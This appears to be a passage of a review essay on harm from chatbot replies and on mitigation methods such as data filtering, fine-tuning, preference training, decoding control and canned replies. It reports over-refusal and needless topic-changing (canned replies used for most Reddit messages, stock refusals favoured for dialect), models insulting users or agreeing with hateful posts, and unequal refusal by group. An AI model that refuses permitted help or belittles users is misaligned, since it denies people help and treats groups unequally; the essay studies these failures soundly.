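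A chatbot can also help people deal with hostility from others. A survey of young gay and bisexual men in Taiwan found that 34.4% had been harassed online and 60.3% offline. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *Surfacing and Applying Meaning* and describe a chatbot they designed with LGBTQ+ people there. In a trial with eleven people, it helped participants reinterpret hostile posts and put their own experiences into words. An ordinary assistant without such careful design will not necessarily give the same help.

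These benefits complicate the case for unequal burden but don't refute it. Someone who turned to a chatbot because they had nobody else has more to lose from an insulting reply than someone who can close the chat and talk to a supportive friend. The users who value chatbots most may therefore be hurt most by a hostile or dismissive reply, although Hobbs and colleagues did not test this.

### When a refusal feels like rejection

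Ni and Yang (2025) propose in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that refusals can do similar harm. They define "abrupt refusal secondary harm" as psychological harm that occurs when a chatbot's safety rules suddenly end an emotional conversation. In their account, a user confides in the chatbot and comes to trust it. A phrase such as "I can't continue this conversation" then breaks that trust when the user most needs support. The user may feel abandoned or ashamed, and become less willing to ask anyone for help.

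The proposal draws on attachment theory and on therapy ethics, where stopping treatment without warning counts as abandonment. Ni and Yang also describe users' accounts, including a post on the social network RedNote by someone who felt isolated and helpless after a safety warning interrupted a chat. They present their paper as a concept and a research agenda, and do not measure how often such harm occurs or how severe it is.

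Many people could be affected. Ni and Yang cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of planning or intending suicide in their conversations. With 700 million weekly users in July 2025, that was about a million people a week. The estimate does not show how many of them received an abrupt refusal, or how many felt worse because of it.

The comparison with therapy is also uncertain, because a therapist who leaves ends a relationship, whereas a user can usually start a new chat a moment later. Some refusals comforted Kim and colleagues' participants, although those participants were trying to provoke prejudice, not asking for support. Researchers could test the proposal by varying the wording of refusals that the chatbot would have to make anyway, then asking users how they felt and whether they had sought help elsewhere.

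Ni and Yang expect the worst effects among people whose poverty, isolation or stigma leaves them no other outlet. If so, refusals would hurt these users more even if an assistant refused everyone equally often. If a model also refuses some groups more often, as Gemma did with users who said they were Black, the two problems would add to each other.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies randomly assigned generic hostile replies to members of different groups and compared the effects. Wenzel et al. compared groups but tested the effects of errors rather than hostile replies. Kim et al. studied one group's responses to hostile replies, most of which were about a specific stereotype. The central claim about generic insults therefore relies on combining results from different situations.

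To test directly whether insulting replies burden women more than men, researchers could ask women and men to write a short post about being treated unfairly at work. Each would receive one of three replies: a generic insult such as "Nice try, kiddo", a dull reply such as "I don't know what to say", or a civil answer to the post. They would then report their mood, their confidence in what they had written, and whether they would post again. If the burden is unequal, the difference between the effects of the insult and the dull reply should be larger for women. If women reacted more strongly than men to both, the problem would be dismissal in general rather than hostility.

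A few additions would test other parts of the argument. Telling half the participants that a person wrote the reply would show whether a machine's insult hurts less. Asking how much abuse people had received before would help show whether the harm builds up or people get used to insults. Separate readers could rate how believable each post seemed with and without the insult, which would test Yap's claim about credibility.

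The experiment would need about 2,100 participants, many more than the existing studies had. Wenzel et al.'s experiment, for example, had 108. With two groups and three replies, that total would allow about 350 people for each combination of group and reply, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the effects on the two groups.

An experiment would also mean deliberately insulting people, including some who have already had a lot of abuse. Kim and colleagues screened their applicants, monitored them during the task and offered counselling, and still recommended follow-up support for five of the 20. A single "Nice try, kiddo" is much milder than 45 minutes of prejudice, and researchers could explain the deception immediately afterwards. But they could not ethically expose people to months of such replies, which would do the most harm if the effects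 of insults accumulate.

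## Ways to reduce harmful default replies, and what they cost

DialoGPT's developers removed rude language from its training data, and the model still learned to insult people in ordinary words. Developers have also tried training models further, changing how they pick words, and replacing bad replies before the user sees them. Most of these methods reduce insults, but some make models worse at handling minority dialects, and others replace an insult with another generic reply.

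### Filtering the training data

A classifier can judge a whole comment, so it may catch put-downs that a blocklist misses. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) tried two ways of using one to filter Reddit conversations. The first removed every pair in which the classifier flagged the message or the reply as offensive, which left 70% of the data. The second removed every comment by anyone who had more than 12% of their posts flagged, which left 30%. The first method produced the safer model even though it removed less. Xu, Ju and colleagues concluded that many usually civil people sometimes post something offensive, so excluding the worst offenders leaves plenty of abuse behind.

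Checking messages as well as replies when filtering training data closes a gap in DialoGPT's blocklist, which could let through a friendly reply that agreed with a slur. But a model trained without any abuse has not learned how to respond to it. Xu, Ju and colleagues point out that their models often copied the user's words, so a model trained this way might repeat a user's insult.

Filters also remove harmless text, and they remove more of it from some groups than others. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to look for African American English in 12 openly available collections of training text, and found it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents. In FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages used as a baseline, the share was 0.0009%.

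One of the collections, C4, exists both with and without its blocklist, so the effect of the list is easy to calculate:

| | Without the blocklist | With the blocklist | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Documents classified as African American English | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |

Documents that the classifier labelled as African American English were about five times as likely to be removed. However, the classifier was not very accurate. Three native speakers with a background in linguistics checked a sample and found recognisable features of the dialect in fewer than half the texts. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so some of the 37% was not the language of ordinary speakers.

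The blocklist removed some harmful text but left a lot behind. The annotators considered 28.9% of the remaining texts unsuitable for a model to produce and 24.5% to reinforce stereotypes, although they hardly agreed with one another on either point. For 51% of the remaining texts with features of the dialect, they doubted that the writer was a native speaker. Some of these texts came from companies imitating the dialect, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below".

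Newer filters use models instead of word lists, but 13 of the 16 that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream English. The C4 blocklist also changed which features of the dialect survived, making sentences without the verb "to be", such as "he running", much less common. Amazon's assistant Rufus often failed on questions phrased this way. Nobody has traced that failure to a filter, but a model trained on few examples of a construction is more likely to make errors on it.

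Weaker filtering would solve only part of the problem. Deas and colleagues found that most filters were more likely to keep transcripts of natural speech than song lyrics and tweets, but few such transcripts are online. The choice of sources may therefore matter more than the filters. Collecting more dialect text without its speakers' consent would create privacy risks.

### Fine-tuning on chosen conversations

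Fine-tuning on a few thousand civil conversations takes few resources and works well when the user is civil too. Xu, Ju and colleagues compared Facebook's Blender chatbot with an earlier version trained only on Reddit. In friendly small talk, a classifier flagged 8.1% of the earlier version's replies and 1.8% of Blender's. In Reddit conversations, the figures were 19.3% and 10.0%.

They then tested both versions on conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. Polite fine-tuning mattered most in these conversations but made no visible difference. People judged 57.2% of the earlier version's replies acceptable and 55.0% of Blender's.

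Baheti and colleagues tried to teach DialoGPT not to agree with offensive comments. They used classifiers to label replies in 5 million Reddit threads as safe or offensive, and as agreeing or neutral. They then fine-tuned the model on samples of about 250,000 threads with confident labels. In one method, they trained it only on the desired kind of reply. In the other, they trained it on every kind, with a marker for each, and then supplied the marker for the kind they wanted.

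Fine-tuning on safe replies alone had an unwelcome effect. According to the classifiers, the share of offensive replies fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, but agreement with offensive comments rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. Fine-tuning on replies that were both safe and neutral avoided this. People then judged the best version of each method on 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment:

| | Offensive | Agreed | Disagreed | Made sense in context |
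|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DialoGPT | 26.0% | 21.2% | 7.2% | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuned on desired replies only | 18.4% | 17.2% | 8.4% | 77.2% |
| Fine-tuned with markers | 22.8% | 21.6% | 9.2% | 84.0% |

The better method reduced offensive replies by 29%, from 65 to 46, and agreeing replies by 19%, from 53 to 43. The drop in agreeing replies is small enough to be due to chance. The fine-tuned model made sense more often than the original, so greater incoherence does not explain that drop.

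Baheti and colleagues also left disagreement out of the training, because their classifier confidently labelled only about 10,000 replies as disagreeing. The resulting model more often stays neutral after a hateful comment. That is better than endorsing the comment, but the person it is about can still take a neutral reply as indifference.

### Preference training

Preference training can penalise condescension that no word list would catch, but only if the raters notice it. Reward models do much of the rating. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 17 of these models work equally well for African American English.

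They started with 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and used a program to rewrite everything in the dialect. On average, the 17 reward models picked the better reply 78% of the time in the original English and 74% in the dialect. All 17 did worse in the dialect, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

The errors included stock refusals. For a question about where to have a sick dog put down, one reward model preferred a sympathetic answer in the mainstream English version but "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" in the dialect version. Training on such scores could teach an assistant to refuse questions like this one.

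This example may exaggerate the danger. The question was identical in both versions, and only the wording of the replies differed. A short refusal contains little for the program to rewrite, while a longer, kinder answer picks up many dialect features, and the reward model may have scored it lower because of them. Most assistants answer in mainstream English whatever the user writes, so a better test would put only the user's message in dialect and leave both replies unchanged.

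The rewritten text was also sometimes odd, with "uploat" for "upload". On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six reward models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no clear difference. The drop in accuracy is reasonable evidence of a problem, but it is much less certain that reward models generally score the dialect lower.

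All 17 models also gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English when the user's message was in dialect. It is unclear whether this harms anyone. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used their dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English. People may want an assistant to understand their dialect without imitating it.

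Preference training can also remove the prejudice that raters notice and leave the rest. Haq and Saldías cite work by Hofmann and colleagues on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI trained with human feedback. These models produced positive descriptions of African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but still produced negative judgements when only dialect suggested the speaker's race.

### Partial answers and teaching reasons

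OpenAI introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5 in August 2025. This form of training is based on whether the model's reply is safe, rather than only on whether the model should accept the request. The model can then give a general or partial answer where it might previously have refused.

The invented sum used earlier to explain refusals shows why this helps. A full answer earned 1 point if the request was harmless and cost 20 if it was harmful, and a refusal earned 0. Suppose that a general answer earns 0.4 points for a harmless request and costs 1 for a harmful one. If a request has a 6% chance of being harmful, the average rewards are:

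- Full answer: 0.94 × 1 − 0.06 × 20 = −0.26
- General answer: 0.94 × 0.4 − 0.06 × 1 = 0.32
- Refusal: 0

The general answer is now the best choice for any request with a chance of harm between about 3% and 29%. Many innocent users who would have received a refusal get some help.

Replacing refusals with vaguer answers may only make unequal treatment harder to see. If mentioning a disability or a nationality makes a request look riskier, the user gets a vaguer answer. A refusal is obvious, but someone who receives a vague answer can't easily tell that another user got a better one.

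Another approach is to teach a model the reasons for good behaviour instead of correcting one kind of reply at a time. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Training directly on cases like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but did not improve results in separate audits.

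This approach is attractive for preventing put-downs in ordinary words, because they vary too much to list. A model trained never to write "Nice try, kiddo" could still write "Bless you for trying", but one that had learned a general reason not to belittle people might avoid both. Kutasov and colleagues' test of dilemmas did not measure condescension, however, so it is unknown whether the benefit extends to it.

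Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Vicuna showed a similar limit in 2025, when it argued against prejudice expressed without slurs but joined in when slurs appeared.

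### Steering the choice of words

Developers can also change the decoding rule without changing the model. The simplest way is to forbid certain words. Xu, Ju and colleagues tried this with two word lists and Blender's beam search. On Reddit conversations, a classifier flagged 10.0% of the original replies, 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with the other. Most of the offensive replies evidently did not depend on the forbidden words.

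Sheng and colleagues designed a subtler method called SalienSimTop-k. It uses two sets of phrases from their labelled replies: phrases that are much more common in attacks, such as "you're being a", and phrases that are much more common in other replies, such as "thank you for". The program represents each phrase by the average of DialoGPT's embeddings for its words. It then builds the reply one word at a time:

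1. It keeps the 40 most likely next words and draws 10 candidates from them at random.
2. It adds the first candidate to the previous four words and averages the embeddings of all five.
3. It calculates how similar this average is to the attack phrases and to the other phrases.
4. If the five words are no closer to the attack phrases than to the others, it accepts the candidate. Otherwise it tries the next one.
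5. If all ten candidates fail, it deletes the last word of the reply and chooses again from there.

The program does not check the first five words of a reply. It also stops checking after stepping back five times, so that it cannot loop forever.

Suppose the reply so far is "I have to say you're being". The table gives invented similarities for the first three candidates.

| Candidate | Five words compared | Similarity to attacks | Similarity to other replies | Decision |
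|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | "to say you're being a" | 0.46 | 0.41 | Reject |
| "ridiculous" | "to say you're being ridiculous" | 0.49 | 0.40 | Reject |
| "generous" | "to say you're being generous" | 0.42 | 0.45 | Accept |

The reply continues from "generous". If all ten candidates had failed, the program would have deleted "being" and returned to "I have to say you're". It might then have accepted "right", which has similarities of 0.38 and 0.47.

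### How well SalienSimTop-k worked

Sheng and colleagues compared their method with three others. The first was the copy of DialoGPT they had fine-tuned on replies about working from home. The second added a nonsense phrase to each post, "Franç casterbecca Unsure filler willpower", which a search had found to make attacks less likely. The third was the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), which uses a classifier to adjust the model's internal calculations as it generates each word.

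In the table, the first two columns give the percentage of replies that a classifier flagged as attacks on two of the four topics. The third gives the number of attacks that people found in 400 replies across all four topics. Coherence and relevance are average human ratings from 1 to 5.

| Method | Black Lives Matter | Working from home | Attacks in 400 | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
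| Original DialoGPT | 21.7% | 7.1% | 31 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Nonsense phrase | 12.6% | 3.9% | 22 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| PPLM | 11.1% | 3.0% | 8 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 11.0% | 1.9% | 24 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| SalienSimTop-k | 6.7% | 2.0% | 9 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Fine-tuning and SalienSimTop-k | 3.6% | 0.2% | 12 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

SalienSimTop-k's relevance score of 3.3 is the average of its published scores for the four topics (3.2, 3.2, 3.6 and 3.1). The paper gives this average as 4.1, which must be a mistake.

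The fall from 31 attacks to 9 is unlikely to be due to chance, so the method clearly worked. Only the classifier's results support Sheng and colleagues' claim that it is the most effective single method, since people found about as many attacks with PPLM. Its advantage over PPLM is that the replies remained coherent. Combining the method with fine-tuning gave the best classifier results, but people found 12 attacks, so the combination may be no better than the method alone.

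The extra computing is modest. Retrying a word or stepping back accounted for 13% of the program's decoding operations, and a reply still took less than a second.

The method can miss generic insults. "You're a troll" is so short that the model finishes it before the checks begin. Longer replies can also get through, and one of the published examples contains "I'm sure you're a troll". Averaging the embeddings discards word order, so "I'm sure you're not wrong" and "I'm not sure you're wrong" get the same score.

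An example that Sheng and colleagues present as a success shows a more serious problem. Someone posted that many people were trying to misrepresent Black Lives Matter. DialoGPT had replied "I hate how much of a victim complex you guys have", but with SalienSimTop-k it replied "This is so true".

That reply is supportive under this post, but it is a generic agreement, and under a post that called Black Lives Matter a terrorist group it would endorse the accusation. The method seems likely to encourage such replies, because "you are right" is among the phrases it steers towards and its check does not use the post. The evaluation could not detect this harm, since it counted only attacks on the person who had posted.

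### Replacing the reply

Developers can also check each reply before it is sent and replace it if necessary. Xu, Ju and colleagues ran a classifier on both the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If it flagged either, the system sent a canned reply. One version began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" and thanked the user for sharing. The other changed the subject to one of 1,087 safe topics, chosen at random.

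This worked much better than polite fine-tuning. In the conversations designed to provoke a chatbot, the share of acceptable replies rose from 55.0% to 87.2%. Training the classifier on conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to make chatbots misbehave then raised the share to 94.4%. People found these systems about as engaging as the original. Because the classifier also checks the user's message, the method can stop a chatbot from agreeing with hate as well as from starting an insult.

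However, "I'm not sure what to say" is a politer form of "I don't know". If a woman quoted the abuse she had received at work, her message could easily trigger the classifier, and this reply would be a poor answer. The other version might ask whether she would like to talk about paddleboarding, one of the researchers' example topics. The researchers also considered avoiding whole subjects, including religion, politics and medical advice. The chatbot could then refuse to discuss a user's faith, even if the user mentioned it only in passing.

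Xu, Ju and colleagues also trained Blender to produce the canned replies itself, so it would not need a separate classifier. They replaced the original reply in flagged training pairs with an apology or a change of subject. A classifier then flagged 0.1% to 1.8% of the model's replies to Reddit messages, compared with 10.0% before.

The method removed most of the hostility, but in rougher conversations the models mostly changed the subject with a canned reply. Three fine-tuned versions did this for 50% to 66% of Reddit messages, and a version trained from scratch did it for 97%. The filter described earlier had removed only 30% of Reddit pairs, so the models almost certainly used the canned reply far more often than necessary. In friendly small talk, they used it at most 1.2% of the time.

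*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes an attempt to correct this overuse in a later Blender model. The developers trained it partly on safe conversations in which the canned reply was marked as wrong. They also varied the wording of the canned reply with templates that mention the subject of the conversation, which makes it a little more specific but still doesn't give the user an answer.

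The best wording may depend on the goal. Xu, Ju and colleagues cite studies by Chin and colleagues in which people preferred a chatbot that responded to abuse with an apology and some emotion over one that avoided the subject or retaliated. Paranjape and colleagues found that avoiding the subject and asking for the user's name was the most effective way to prevent further abuse. Neither result concerns users whose messages a classifier has flagged by mistake.

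### When the classifier mistakes dialect for abuse

Such mistakes affect some people more than others. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They fine-tuned it on harmless comments, steered it with PPLM, steered it with a second model (a method called GeDi), and generated ten texts at a time and kept the least toxic.

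All four methods relied on the same set of labelled comments, and such labels are often biased. Raters who do not know African American English tend to mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments mention minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat a word like "gay" or "Muslim" as a sign of abuse. Any method that uses such labels will steer the model away from harmless language as well.

The researchers measured the damage with perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely words. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in mainstream English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

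Stronger detoxification widened the perplexity gap between dialects. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on mainstream English. GeDi at full strength raised that ratio to almost 400. Few developers would choose such an extreme setting, but the gap also grew at milder ones.

People also noticed the difference when they compared continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect. Every method made the text less toxic, but also more likely to go off topic when the tweet was in African American English. For one tweet about a man disrespecting a woman, GeDi's continuation of the mainstream version was readable, but its continuation of the African American English version was "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

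These numbers are little evidence of how large the problem is now, because GPT-2 was continuing tweets rather than answering users, and today's assistants are far more capable. But the cause could persist wherever developers train on biased labels. Xu, Pathak and colleagues mention Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

Even a small difference in error rates adds up over a conversation. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages in mainstream English and 6% of those in African American English. If the errors are independent, someone who sends 20 harmless messages has a 33% chance of receiving at least one canned reply if they write in mainstream English, and a 71% chance if they write in African American English.

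### What each method fixes, and who pays

The table compares the methods by their main benefit and by the people most likely to bear the cost.

| Method | What it reduces | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the data | Abuse in the training conversations | Speakers of minority dialects, whose harmless text disappears too |
| Fine-tuning on civil replies | Insults in calm conversations | Targets of hateful comments, if the model agrees with them more often |
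| Preference training | Insults that raters notice | Users whose dialect the reward model judges less accurately |
| Safe completions | Unnecessary refusals | Users who look risky and get vaguer answers |
| Teaching reasons | Possibly harms that nobody listed | Unknown for dismissive replies |
| SalienSimTop-k | Attacks on the user | Targets of hateful posts, if the model answers with generic agreement |
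| Canned replies | Both insults and agreement with abuse | Users whose harmless messages the classifier flags |

The burden on developers is small by comparison. SalienSimTop-k adds a modest amount of computation, and a few thousand civil conversations are enough for fine-tuning. Developers can also easily miss the drawbacks for users, because a test that only counts insults will score a change of subject as a success.

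Canned replies make sense where an insult or an endorsement would be very harmful and a dull answer would do little harm, as in casual chat. They are a bad choice for a service that people use to talk about abuse or discrimination, because many ordinary messages there will contain words that trigger the classifier. Fine-tuning and preference training suit such a service better, since they can teach a model to respond to what the person has written.

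Two additions to the usual tests would make the drawbacks of these methods easier to see. Developers could send the model the same harmless messages in several dialects, preferably written by people who speak them, and count the canned or vague replies to each. They could also check how every supposedly improved reply reads as a response to a hateful post. This would catch replies such as "This is so true", which pass a test for insults but endorse the post.
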